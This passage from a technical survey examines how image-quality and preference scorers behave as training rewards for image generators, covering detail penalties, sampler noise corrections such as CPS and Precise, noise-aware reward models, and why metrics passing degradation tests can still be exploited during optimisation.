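CLIP, BLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore all gave the detailed images lower average scores for all six generators. LAION-Aesthetics, which does not use the prompt, always gave them higher averages. Most of the drops from the other five scorers were small. For example, the average PickScore for SDXL images fell by 0.064, while SDXL leads Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 1.164.

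In the same study, the team used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to generate a detailed image for each of 360,000 prompts from the Pick-a-Pic collection, and compared it with the two older images already in the collection. On the test set, PickScore scored the detailed image higher than the better of the two older ones in 75% of cases, HPSv2 in 72%, ImageReward in 58% and CLIP in 53%, which is close to chance. The newer generator probably helped the detailed images, so this result doesn't contradict the table, but it shows that any penalty on detail is often too small to decide the comparison.

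Ba and colleagues propose two scores to remove the penalty. The ICT (image-contained-text) score measures how much of the prompt an image expresses. Its training labels for ordinary images come from a capped CLIP similarity,

$$C(I,P)=\min\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{CLIP}(I,P)}{\theta},\,1\right)$$

so that an image above the threshold $\theta$ gets full marks and extra detail can't lower them. The detailed images get a label of 1 automatically. The HP (high-preference) score looks only at the image and learns to put the detailed image above the preferred older one, and that one above the rejected one. The combined ICT-HP score is the product of the two.

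ICT-HP averages 88.8% accuracy on the test set, against 79.0% for PickScore. But that lead comes from the pairs with a detailed image, where ICT-HP scores 100%. The team decided in advance that the detailed image was the best, and experts checked whether samples met the requirements rather than choosing between the images in each pair. A scorer could get these pairs right by recognising the style of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On the pairs of older images, where people made the choice, ICT-HP scores 66.4% and PickScore 74.8%.

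A human comparison provides better evidence for the new scores. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and chose those from a generator trained on ICT-HP over those from one trained on PickScore 71.4% of the time. This supports using ICT-HP as a training reward, but it doesn't show that a penalty on detail caused PickScore's weaker result.

### Does the formula explain the penalty?

Ba and colleagues explain the penalty with information theory. They first split the information in an image into the part it shares with the prompt and the part that the prompt doesn't mention, such as texture and atmosphere. Call the shared part $m$, the extra part $e$ and the information in the prompt $T$. They then approximate CLIP's similarity score as

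$$s\approx\frac{m}{\sqrt{T\,(m+e)}}$$

As a generator improves, its images at first express more of the prompt, so $m$ grows and the score rises. Later, the extra detail grows faster than the shared part. The researchers conclude that the denominator then grows faster than the numerator and the score falls.

That last step needs a stronger condition. Because of the square root, when shared information grows by a factor of $k$, the score falls only if total information grows by a factor of more than $k^2$. Suppose $T=6$, $m=4$ and $e=5$, which gives a score of 0.54. If $m$ rises to 5 and $e$ to 7, the extra part has grown faster, but the score rises to 0.59. With $m$ at 5, detail would have to increase much more to lower the score, for example to $e=11$, which gives 0.51.

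If the approximation is right, the score does penalize added detail in an image that already expresses the whole prompt. In that case $m$ equals $T$ and can't grow, so any increase in $e$ lowers the score. With $T=m=6$, raising $e$ from 6 to 18 lowers the score from 0.71 to 0.50.

I have more doubts about the approximation, which the team states without deriving it. It would be exact if an image and a prompt were each a list of equally important features, and CLIP's vectors recorded which features were present. The shared features would then determine the numerator, and the lengths of the two lists would determine the denominator. But CLIP's vectors are learned, and they don't have to record every visible detail. Ba and colleagues even say that CLIP's encoders keep only the minimum image information needed to match text. If so, much of the extra detail would never reach the vector, and the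 denominator would hardly grow. Some details would still be kept because other captions might mention them, so a weaker form of the argument may hold.

It is even less clear that the formula applies to preference reward models. PickScore and HPSv2 still compare an image vector with a text vector, but training on human choices can change what those vectors represent. ImageReward doesn't use this comparison.

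The pattern of the drops doesn't fit the theory well either. If scorers penalize images that already fully express their prompts, the best generators should be affected most. But for ImageReward and PickScore, the largest drop was on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weakest of the six. A simpler explanation is that the older generator depicted the main subject less faithfully when the prompt became longer. The team filtered out refined prompts that conflicted with the originals, but this doesn't guarantee that every generator followed the prompts that remained.

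Taken literally, the formula also implies that random noise should lower the score, because it adds a great deal of information unrelated to the prompt. Mild blur should raise the score, because it removes fine detail while leaving the subject recognisable. Xu's results for PickScore and HPSv2 fit the prediction for blur, but a single experiment on faces is weak support, and other causes could produce the same rise.

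The proposed remedy has a related problem. In the theory, the HP score depends only on the extra information in the image, and noise counts as extra information. The trained HP network may well treat noise and real detail differently, but JPEG file size, which the team uses as a sign of visual richness, doesn't distinguish them. The team reports that training with HP raised file size from 313 to 335, but added grain would also raise it.

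## Noise and blur that the image generator itself adds during training

In the tests described so far, researchers damaged images on purpose. When a scorer supplies the training reward, the procedure that produces the images can also add noise or blur. One widely used way of training flow-matching generators leaves visible noise in the finished images. Other methods score an image before it is finished, when only a blurred prediction of it is available. In both cases, the scorer's response to noise or blur affects what the generator learns.

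### How a generator turns noise into an image

Diffusion and flow-matching models start from random noise and remove it in steps. Many of them work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. The training data for a flow-matching model are mixtures of a clean image $x_0$ and Gaussian noise $x_1$:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

The noise level $t$ runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. From the mixture, the network learns to predict the velocity $v=x_1-x_0$. Its prediction $\hat v$ gives an estimate of each ingredient:

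$$\hat x_0=x_t-t\,\hat v,\qquad \hat x_1=x_t+(1-t)\,\hat v$$

The ordinary sampler moves to a lower noise level $t'$ by mixing these two estimates in new proportions:

$$x_{t'}=(1-t')\,\hat x_0+t'\,\hat x_1$$

The network then makes a new prediction from the result. At $t'=0$ the noise term disappears and the image is finished. Older diffusion models use different proportions but follow the same idea.

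### Why training needs randomness

Reinforcement learning works by raising the probability of the steps that led to high-scoring images, but it can't do that in this sampler because each step has only one possible outcome. Different starting noise still produces different images, but that noise doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so training can't improve it.

Flow-GRPO and a similar method, DanceGRPO, therefore add fresh noise at every step. Their sampler is called Flow-SDE, after the stochastic differential equation behind it, and a setting $\eta$ controls how much noise it adds. Training suffers when $\eta$ is too low. Wang and Yu (2025) trained a generator to render text in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*. Neither Flow-GRPO nor their own method converged properly at $\eta=0.1$, and both did best at 0.7.

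### How Flow-SDE leaves noise in the finished image

Flow-SDE removes some of the old noise at each step to make room for the new. With a step size of $\Delta t=t-t'$ and a fresh noise sample $\epsilon$, the update is

$$x_{t'}=(1-t')\,\hat x_0+\Big(t'-\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t}{2t}\Big)\hat x_1+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\sigma_t$ sets the strength of the fresh noise. The old and new noise are independent, so their squares add. Wang and Yu work out the total:

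$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{t'^2+\frac{(\sigma_t\Delta t)^2}{t}+\Big(\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t}{2t}\Big)^2}$$

The total should be $t'$, so the other two terms are excess. The network is set to remove noise of strength $t'$, but its input contains more, so some noise remains.

Both excess terms shrink as the steps get smaller, but reinforcement learning uses few steps to save time. The last step shows how much this matters. Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t=\eta\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$. If $\eta$ is 0.7, the steps are equal and everything before the last step was exact, the formula leaves noise of 0.22 in the finished latent with four steps, 0.08 with ten and 0.0007 with a thousand. (The starting noise has a strength of 1.)

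DanceGRPO keeps $\sigma_t$ constant, by default at 0.3, so the subtraction overshoots near the end of sampling, when there is hardly any old noise left to remove. Under the same assumptions, its last step leaves a noise level of 0.105 with ten steps and 0.046 even with a thousand.

### A constant offset and a change of ranking

Leftover noise doesn't necessarily harm training, because Flow-GRPO standardises the scores within each group of images made for one prompt. Training makes the steps that produced an image more likely if its standardised score, called the advantage, is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a scorer would give three clean images 20, 21 and 22 points. The table shows how noise could change these made-up scores.

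| Effect of the noise | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 21 | 22 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| Every score falls by 3 | 17 | 18 | 19 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| Image 3 loses slightly more | 17 | 18 | 18.2 | −1.40, +0.51, +0.89 |
| Image 3 loses much more | 19 | 20 | 18.5 | −0.27, +1.34, −1.07 |

The constant offset in the second row cancels out. The average reward during training is lower, but the generator learns exactly what it would have learned from clean images. In the last row, the noise lowers the scores of the first two images by 1 point each and the third by 3.5. This gives the best image a strongly negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. The third row is an intermediate case, where the order is unchanged but the second image gets credit that should go to the third.

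The same amount of noise could plausibly lower some images' scores more than others. Busy texture partly hides noise, so a scorer that detects visible grain could penalise a clear sky more than a forest. A scorer that treats grain as detail could instead favour the sky.

Wang and Yu claim that preference reward models often score and rank noisy samples inaccurately, which would mislead training. Their sample images show clear noise that grows with $\eta$, but they don't report how often it changes the ranking of the images in a group. One could test this by finishing each sample twice, once with the noisy last step and once with the ordinary one, and comparing the rankings. Without such a test, the evidence for misranking is indirect and comes from how well training works after the noise is removed.

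### The corrected update

Wang and Yu's alternative is Coefficients-Preserving Sampling (CPS). It requires the image and the total noise to have exactly the strengths that the schedule prescribes at every step. An older diffusion sampler, DDIM, already meets this requirement, and they adapt its approach to flow matching:

$$x_{t'}=(1-t')\,\hat x_0+t'\cos\!\Big(\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\Big)\hat x_1+t'\sin\!\Big(\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\Big)\epsilon$$

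Since $\cos^2+\sin^2=1$, the two noise terms always have a combined strength of $t'$. For example, with $\eta=0.7$ and $t'=0.4$, the old noise has strength 0.18 and the fresh noise 0.36, and their squares add up to $0.4^2$. In the last step $t'$ is 0, so both noise terms vanish and only the predicted clean image remains.

The same comparison explains why Flow-SDE goes wrong. When fresh noise of variance $x$ is added, the old noise has to shrink from $t'$ to $\sqrt{t'^2-x}$ to keep the total noise level at $t'$. For small $x$ this is close to $t'-x/(2t')$, and Flow-SDE uses nearly the same approximation, with $t$ in place of $t'$. The approximation works well only when the fresh noise is weak compared with the noise that should remain, so it fails for large steps and near the end of sampling.

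Wang and Yu trained generators with both samplers.

| Reward | Before training | Flow-SDE | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, FLUX.1-schnell | 21.86 | 23.39 | 23.78 |
| PickScore, FLUX.1-dev | 22.06 | 23.90 | 24.25 |
| HPSv2 | 0.304 | 0.364 | 0.377 |
| Text accuracy | 0.579 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The text reward compares the words in the image with the requested words. GenEval checks whether the image has the right objects in the right number, colour and position. CPS increased the gain from training by 19% to 25% on the preference rewards and by 2% on the text reward. It did not increase the gain on GenEval, though the model learned faster with CPS on both GenEval and the text reward.

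We would expect this pattern if noise disturbs preference scorers more than it disturbs programs that read text or count objects. However, text accuracy and GenEval can't rise above 1, so they had little room to improve. The gain in text accuracy looks larger relative to the remaining errors, since its gap to 1 shrank by about a quarter, from 0.034 to 0.025.

The final tests used the ordinary sampler without added noise, so the higher scores don't come from comparing clean test images with noisy ones. Something other than better rankings could still explain the higher scores. Flow-SDE trains the generator on noisy states that don't occur in normal use, and CPS reduces this mismatch. The HPSv2 experiment also used different randomness settings, 0.7 for CPS and 0.3 for DanceGRPO. Wang and Yu simplified the probability formula for CPS as well, but the same change to Flow-GRPO sped up early training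 without much effect on the final score.

Clean samples didn't prevent reward hacking either, since Wang and Yu say that the optimised images often contain too much detail.

### A much smaller effect in MixGRPO

Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) also compared the two samplers in *MixGRPO*. Their method adds randomness only within a window of four steps and uses the ordinary sampler for the rest. The window moves gradually from the noisy end towards the clean end during training. They trained FLUX.1-dev on the first three scorers in the table and held out UnifiedReward.

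| Scorer | Before training | Flow-SDE | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.313 | 0.367 | 0.369 |
| PickScore | 0.227 | 0.237 | 0.238 |
| ImageReward | 1.088 | 1.629 | 1.645 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.370 | 3.418 | 3.419 |

CPS does better on every scorer, but its gain on ImageReward is only about 3% larger, and the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Li and colleagues take the result as support for their view that grain leads reward models to favour fine texture over sound structure, but the differences are too small to show that.

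CPS should have only a small effect here. Generation took 25 steps and training lasted 300 iterations, with the window moving one step every 25 iterations, so the window never reached the last ten steps. The ordinary sampler always ran those steps and could remove most of the excess noise, leaving little for CPS to correct.

It is also unclear which rule the team tested, because the CPS formula in their appendix may contain a misprint. The formula keeps old noise of strength $t'$ and then adds fresh noise on top, so its total noise is too high.

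Another experiment in the same study shows that damaged training images can do serious harm. To save time, the team replaced some of the ordinary steps with fewer, larger ones. When they did this only after the random window, ImageReward reached 1.528 and PickScore 0.236. In an otherwise identical run, they also did it before the window. The training images lost fine detail and became too saturated, and the damage grew as training continued. ImageReward reached only 1.235, and PickScore ended at 0.223, below the untrained generator's 0.227. The scorers may have ranked the damaged images badly, or the generator may have learned from states unlike those that occur in normal use.

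### Does CPS follow the true process?

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRECISE*, agree that Flow-SDE adds too much noise but show that CPS also has a fault. The estimate $\hat x_0$ is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the current noisy state. CPS treats this average as the actual image, which discards the remaining uncertainty about the result.

A made-up example with a single number shows the effect. Suppose the clean value is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the current state gives almost no hint which it will be. The estimate is then 0. In the true process, the next state at $t'=0.8$ contains 0.2 times the real value plus noise of strength 0.8, so its variance is $0.04+0.64=0.68$. A CPS step that replaces all the old noise starts from 0 in both cases and produces a variance of only 0.64. In general, for a small step of this kind, the missing variance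 is

$$(1-t')^2\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t)\big]$$

This is zero only if the noisy state already determines the clean image.

Zou and colleagues tested CPS on points that should fall equally often on two rings, with radii of 0.5 and 1. Even with a near-perfect estimate of the clean point, CPS put too many points on the inner ring, and this bias remained after 1,280 steps. Given perfect predictions, Flow-SDE approaches the right distribution as the steps get smaller.

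Their own sampler, Precise, holds $\hat x_0$ fixed during each step and solves the resulting equation exactly:

$$x_{t'}=(1-t')\,\hat x_0+t'\rho\,\hat x_1+t'\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\epsilon,\qquad \rho=\Big(\frac{t'(1-t)}{t(1-t')}\Big)^{\eta^2/2}$$

This rule also keeps the total noise at $t'$, so it meets Wang and Yu's requirement. Unlike in CPS, the share of old noise that survives, $\rho$, depends on the size of the step. With $\eta=1.5$, it is 0.63 for a step from 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.996 for a step from 0.5 to 0.499. CPS with $\eta=0.7$ always keeps a share of 0.45. Dividing the process into more steps under CPS therefore replaces most of the noise more often, and each replacement discards uncertainty again.

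Precise is still an approximation, because the estimate of the clean image changes during a step. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Zou and colleagues compared single steps of Precise and the Flow-SDE rule with a reference that divided each step into 400 smaller steps. The average error was 0.048 for Precise and 0.485 for the Flow-SDE rule. But the test used $\eta=1.5$ for both, which is about twice Flow-GRPO's usual setting and makes Flow-GRPO's excess noise worse.

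The team then trained generators with all three samplers, using PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIP's similarity score as rewards. ImageReward was held out.

| Generator and number of steps | Scorer | Flow-GRPO | CPS | Precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 10 | PickScore | 23.242 | 23.670 | 23.745 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 30 | PickScore | 23.227 | 23.288 | 23.421 |
| FLUX.2 Klein, 20 | PickScore | 22.591 | 22.486 | 22.791 |
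| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 10 | ImageReward | 1.627 | 1.607 | 1.615 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 30 | ImageReward | 1.528 | 1.542 | 1.548 |

CPS leads Flow-GRPO by 0.43 points of PickScore with ten steps, but by only 0.06 with thirty. The smaller gap fits the derivation, since Flow-SDE leaves less excess noise when the steps are smaller. However, the thirty-step runs also had fewer training iterations. On FLUX.2 Klein, CPS falls behind Flow-GRPO.

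The held-out results are less favourable to the cleaner samplers. With ten steps, where Flow-SDE is noisiest, Flow-GRPO has the highest ImageReward of the three. Removing the noise clearly helped raise the score that training optimised, but these figures don't show a comparable benefit on the held-out scores. Each result comes from a single training run, and the team didn't ask people to judge the images.

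### Scoring an image before it is finished

Some training methods compare images at intermediate steps, and some selection methods discard weak candidates early to save computing time. The usual scorers can't process noisy latents, so these methods decode the estimate $\hat x_0$ and score the resulting image. Early in the process, this image is blurred because $\hat x_0$ averages many possible clean images whose edges and textures lie in different places. The same average causes the bias in CPS.

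Early blur can easily change a ranking because it affects some pictures more than others. A cartoon with flat colours and thick outlines looks nearly finished while a detailed photograph is still blurred. In *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2025) describe this failure in a method that generates many candidates and repeatedly discards the lowest-scoring ones. They report that reward models trained on clean images rank early predictions differently from the finished images, and show examples from 60% of the way through generation. The reward models give higher scores to simple, cartoonish images with strong edges, so the method may discard candidates that would have become richly detailed.

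Part of the disagreement may come from the images themselves. If people preferred one image for its fine detail but the other fits the prompt better, noise can hide the detail while leaving the better fit visible. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that such conflicts are common in Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between generated images. In more than 70% of the pairs, the preferred image scored lower than the rejected one on an aesthetic score, CLIP's similarity to the prompt, or both. Both measures come from learned scorers, so the figure doesn't show how often people's preferences would change if they saw the noisy versions.

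### Reward models that expect noise

The same study builds a Latent Reward Model (LRM) from the generator's own network. A diffusion model has already learned to extract features from noisy latents, so LRM doesn't need the blurred prediction or the decoder. It averages the network's features over the image and converts them into a single vector. The score is the cosine similarity between this vector and a vector for the prompt, multiplied by a constant.

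LRM is trained on image pairs from Pick-a-Pic. Each training step converts both images to latents, adds noise of the same randomly chosen strength to each, and uses the Bradley-Terry loss to teach LRM to score the preferred one higher. This assumes that noise doesn't reverse the preference. To make this more likely to hold, the training set includes only pairs in which the preferred image scores at least as high as the other on two measures of prompt fit and at most 0.5 points lower on the aesthetic score, which leaves 168,539 of 511,840 pairs.

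Training takes a noisy latent, generates four possible next steps and scores them. If the gap between the best and worst scores is large enough, the generator learns to prefer the best step. A constant offset in the scores cancels here too. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 when training used only some of the noise levels, which run from 0 (a clean image) to 1,000 (pure noise).

| Noise levels used | PickScore | ImageReward |
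|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.56 | 0.008 |
| 0 to 200 | 20.46 | −0.099 |
| 0 to 700 | 21.02 | 0.309 |
| 750 to 950 | 21.54 | 0.634 |
| 0 to 950 | 21.69 | 0.659 |

Most of the benefit comes from the noisiest stages, where the generator sets the picture's layout and style and the decoded prediction is most blurred. An earlier method, SPO, uses a scorer based on PickScore to score decoded predictions, and skips noise levels above 750 because that scorer is inaccurate there. SPO reaches a PickScore of 21.22 and an ImageReward of 0.168.

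When LRM uses a similar range, 0 to 700, it scores lower than SPO on PickScore but higher on ImageReward. Its clear lead therefore depends on the stages that SPO skips. This shows that LRM gives useful guidance on very noisy images, but it is only indirect evidence that an ordinary scorer would rank them wrongly.

LRM also works only with generators that use the same kind of latent. The version built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the ImageReward score of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses the same encoder, from 0.306 to 0.798. SDXL uses a different encoder, and its GenEval score fell from 49.4% to 40.9%.

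Yu and colleagues retrain a copy of the ordinary scorer on unfinished images, a method they call NARF (noise-aware reward fine-tuning). They run the generator to the end, score the finished image with the original scorer, and train the copy to predict that score from the earlier, blurred picture. The loss is the squared difference between the two scores. Training begins with nearly finished images and moves gradually to noisier ones, and the team saves a separate version of the scorer for each stage. The method needs only 5,000 prompts with four images each, and no human labels.

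Their selection method runs FLUX.1-dev for 35 steps and discards candidates every seven. The retrained versions score the images at steps 7, 14 and 21, and the original scorer is used from step 28. Yu and colleagues report about twice the improvement of the best existing method for the same amount of computation. That figure is for the whole method, which also includes a technique for making the candidates more varied, so it doesn't measure the benefit of NARF alone.

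LRM learns to predict which of two noisy images came from the one that people preferred, while NARF learns to predict the original scorer's score for the finished picture. NARF can therefore correct mistakes caused by early blur, but it cannot correct the scorer's mistakes about finished images. For example, if the original scorer is PickScore and it gives softly blurred faces higher scores, a perfectly trained NARF version will favor the candidates that will end up with such faces.

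## Why passing a degradation test does not make a metric a safe training target

Training a model to raise a scorer's score can make its images worse, even if the scorer tracks blur, noise, JPEG compression and downsampling perfectly and the sampler leaves no stray noise in the images. A degradation test covers a few kinds of change that researchers picked beforehand, while training can produce any change that raises the score.

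### The argument

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, each of which can vary. A test with four degradations measures the scorer's behaviour only along four paths away from each original, so it provides no evidence about the rest of the space of possible images.

The second premise is that optimisation doesn't stay on those paths. Whatever the training method, it will exploit any change that raises the score, even one unrelated to blur or noise.

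If both premises hold, a good test result puts no limit on the scorer's error for the images that the trained model produces. As a made-up example, let $a$ be the sharpness of an image and $b$ the strength of a faint grid pattern that ordinary photographs don't contain. People judge quality as $a-b^2$, but the scorer computes $a+b$. In a blur test $b$ is always 0, so the scorer matches people's judgments exactly. Training that follows the steepest rise in the score increases $a$ and $b$ at the same rate.

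| Increase in both $a$ and $b$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score | +1 | +2 | +4 |
| Change in quality | +0.25 | 0 | −2 |

Quality improves at first, so an early check would make the training look like a success.

Blur and noise are worth testing because image models produce these faults. But training a model to raise a metric's score changes which faults are common, so a grid pattern that hardly any model produces today can become common if it raises the score.

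### How training magnifies a small error

Many training methods add a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for moving away from the distribution of images it produced at the start. If $p_0$ is that starting distribution and $r(x)$ the score of image $x$, training looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right]$$

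The second expectation is the KL divergence between $p$ and $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets how much it costs. The best possible distribution for one prompt or input image is

$$p^*(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $p^*$ into the objective, which then becomes $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p=p^*$.

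An image's final probability is therefore its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, up to the common factor $Z$. If two images start out equally likely and the metric mistakenly scores the worse one 0.03 higher, then with $\beta=0.01$ the worse image ends up $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as likely as the better one.

| β | Worse image's odds against the better one | Worse image's share of the two |
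|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35 to 1 | 57% |
| 0.03 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 0.003 | 22,000 to 1 | over 99.99% |

On a scorer that runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.03 would barely change the correlation with human ratings. Errors on rare images are even easier to miss, because a test set of ordinary images is unlikely to contain them. But if an image starts out a million times less likely than another, it needs to score only $0.01\times\ln(10^6)$, or 0.14 points, higher to become equally likely during training at $\beta=0.01$.

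Real training may not reach the optimum described by the formula, because the run stops early or the model can't represent the ideal distribution. As $\beta$ approaches zero, that optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring images. A method with no penalty relies on something else to limit this concentration, such as a short run or a second training loss.

### What a degradation test can rule out

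By the same formula, if a blurred copy scores $d$ points below the sharp version, the optimum multiplies the blurred copy's probability relative to the sharp one by $e^{-d/\beta}$. A degradation test therefore shows whether training with this penalty would favor that blurred copy over the sharp version, which happens only if the blurred copy scores higher. Blurred faces gained about 0.013 on HPSv2 in Xu's summary measure, and at $\beta=0.01$ a lead of that size makes an image 3.7 times as likely.

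A failed test is therefore much more informative than a passed one. If a scorer rates visibly noisy images as better, as BRISQUE did, researchers can reject it as a training target without training on it. A flat response is a milder warning. Equal scores leave the relative probabilities of sharp and blurred images unchanged, so they don't encourage blur, but they also don't prevent blur that arises for another reason.

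Even this guarantee applies only to pairs in which the model could have produced the sharp version. A restoration network often can't, because its input lacks the necessary detail.

### Eleven metrics as training targets

*Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct early test of the argument. It first screened 17 full-reference metrics. For each metric, an optimiser started from either random noise or a JPEG-compressed copy of an original image, and changed the pixels to bring the image as close as possible to the original, as measured by that metric. The score improved greatly for every metric. Optimising for a few of them, including DISTS and MS-SSIM (a version of SSIM that works at several scales), recovered the original, but many of the others produced an image that looked worse than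 the starting image.

Ding and colleagues trace these failures to metrics that discard information. If a metric reduces two different images to the same internal description, it gives them the same score, so the optimiser may produce the wrong one. GMSD, which compares the strength of edges, is an especially clear example. It reports the standard deviation of the local errors, so an image with a large but uniform error gets the best possible score.

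For the main experiment, the team chose eleven metrics and four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging images by a factor of 4, and compressing them to at most 0.25 bits per pixel. They trained one network for each of the 44 combinations, using the 4,744 originals of the Waterloo database. They first trained each network to minimise the mean absolute error between pixels, then continued training it on its assigned metric. In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric scored best on that metric, so the optimisation had worked.

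Twenty-five people then compared the restored images. They saw two at a time, on either side of the original, and chose the better one, for 4,400 pairs based on 20 photographs. The networks trained on DISTS and LPIPS did best at deblurring, super-resolution and compression, while those trained on MS-SSIM and absolute error did best at denoising. MS-SSIM had no significant advantage over absolute error on any task, although it agrees much better with human ratings on the standard databases. Absolute error also beat many of the more elaborate metrics.

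The next table compares each metric's performance on the standard databases and on the images from this experiment. The LIVE and TID2013 columns give Spearman correlations with human ratings of artificially damaged images. The other columns give the metric's average agreement with a person's choice between two restored images, where 0.5 is chance.

| Metric | LIVE | TID2013 | Denoising | Deblurring | Super-resolution | Compression |
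|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSIM | 0.965 | 0.851 | 0.522 | 0.490 | 0.525 | 0.563 |
| VSI | 0.956 | 0.889 | 0.518 | 0.470 | 0.487 | 0.576 |
| GMSD | 0.948 | 0.823 | 0.417 | 0.454 | 0.469 | 0.567 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.932 | 0.816 | 0.623 | 0.568 | 0.655 | 0.665 |
| DISTS | 0.954 | 0.830 | 0.602 | 0.790 | 0.704 | 0.833 |
| LPIPS | 0.932 | 0.670 | 0.657 | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.834 |

FSIM, VSI and GMSD perform very well on the databases but are close to chance on the restored images, and GMSD is worse than chance on three tasks. LPIPS has the lowest TID2013 correlation in the table but some of the best results on the restored images. The comparison is deliberately hard for the metrics, since each one tends to give its highest scores to images from the network trained on it, and those images appear in 10 of every 55 pairs. This makes the comparison relevant to training, where every image comes from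 a model optimized for the metric.

PieAPP, another neural metric, can evaluate images well even though it is unsuitable as a training target. Ding and colleagues did not train on it because it discards too much information. But when they used it to score images from networks trained on other metrics, it did about as well as DISTS and LPIPS, with agreement of 0.734 on deblurring and 0.822 on compression. None of those networks had been trained on PieAPP, so none had learned to exploit its weak points.

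### Faults that the metrics left behind

The failures depended on each metric's design. FSIM, VSI and GMSD rely heavily on local edge strength, and networks trained on them produced ringing. Networks trained on MAD, which compares image statistics, produced white dots. VIF can rate an image above its original, and networks trained on it exaggerated contrast. Ding and colleagues note that some of these faults don't appear in the databases used to test metrics. This is what the argument predicts. They also warn that the exact artefacts depend on the network and the training method.

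MS-SSIM is a more awkward case because networks trained on it produced blur, which degradation tests do cover. Ordinary SSIM passes the L-test almost perfectly on the same Waterloo database, but that test doesn't cover what a network should do when it doesn't know the missing detail. A network that guesses the exact position of each blade of grass will usually guess wrong, and a metric that compares structure point by point penalises sharp detail in the wrong place, so a blurred average of the possibilities is safer. The metric can therefore rank every blurred copy below the original and still make blur the network's best choice when it doesn't know the detail.

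LPIPS tracked noise well in the OD-CLIP tests, yet the denoising networks trained on LPIPS and DISTS sometimes left noise in smooth areas, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the metrics scoring it as plausible texture. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different noise levels and what remains after denoising is not the same as fresh Gaussian noise.

This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used small networks that return a single answer, and all eleven metrics had access to the original image. Restoration has since moved to generative models that invent plausible detail. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LPIPS now rates older generative networks above diffusion models, even where the diffusion results look more realistic. Partly for that reason,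 researchers have turned to no-reference metrics, both to judge restored images and to train restoration models.

### Training super-resolution models on CLIP-IQA

In *FinPercep-RM*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained three diffusion-based super-resolution models, DiffBIR, SeeSR and DiT4SR, to raise their CLIP-IQA scores. They used reward feedback learning, the direct method from *ImageReward*. They then used the trained models to enlarge photographs from four collections of real low-quality images, and scored the results with CLIP-IQA and several other metrics.

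In all 12 combinations of model and collection, CLIP-IQA rose and every other published metric got worse (42 of 42 comparisons). These are the averages for DiT4SR on one collection, DRealSR, with the team's own scorer, FinPercep-RM, in the last column.

| Metric | Before training | Trained on CLIP-IQA | Trained on FinPercep-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA | 0.548 | 0.562 | 0.574 |
| MUSIQ | 64.950 | 63.456 | 67.823 |
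| MANIQA | 0.627 | 0.608 | 0.651 |
| LIQE | 3.964 | 3.812 | 4.187 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.365 | 0.378 | 0.342 |

The training method doesn't explain the pattern. The team repeated the experiment on another collection, RealLQ250, using DPO, which learns from pairs of images that the scorer has ranked, and GRPO, which Flow-GRPO is based on.

| Training on CLIP-IQA | CLIP-IQA | MANIQA | LIQE |
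|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.578 | 0.632 | 4.356 |
| Reward feedback learning | 0.583 | 0.615 | 4.234 |
| GRPO | 0.589 | 0.602 | 4.056 |
| DPO | 0.591 | 0.608 | 4.123 |

The two methods that raised CLIP-IQA the most also worsened the other metrics the most, as one would expect if the gains came at the expense of those metrics.

Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking and show images with local artefacts and an unnatural, painted look. They don't report a test in which people compared these images with the output of the untrained models, so the evidence of lower quality comes from the sample images and the other metrics. The declines are modest, roughly 0.8 to 1.5 points on MUSIQ. A few figures also look doubtful, such as DiffBIR's LIQE score, which falls from 4.003 to 3.889 on two different collections.

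Training on CLIP-IQA also seems not to have been very effective at raising CLIP-IQA scores. In 5 of the 12 combinations, the model trained on FinPercep-RM ended with a higher CLIP-IQA score than the model trained on CLIP-IQA, so those CLIP-IQA runs had not reached the highest score available. Better settings might have reduced the harm, or they might have raised the score further and made the images worse.

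### A scorer with a map of defects

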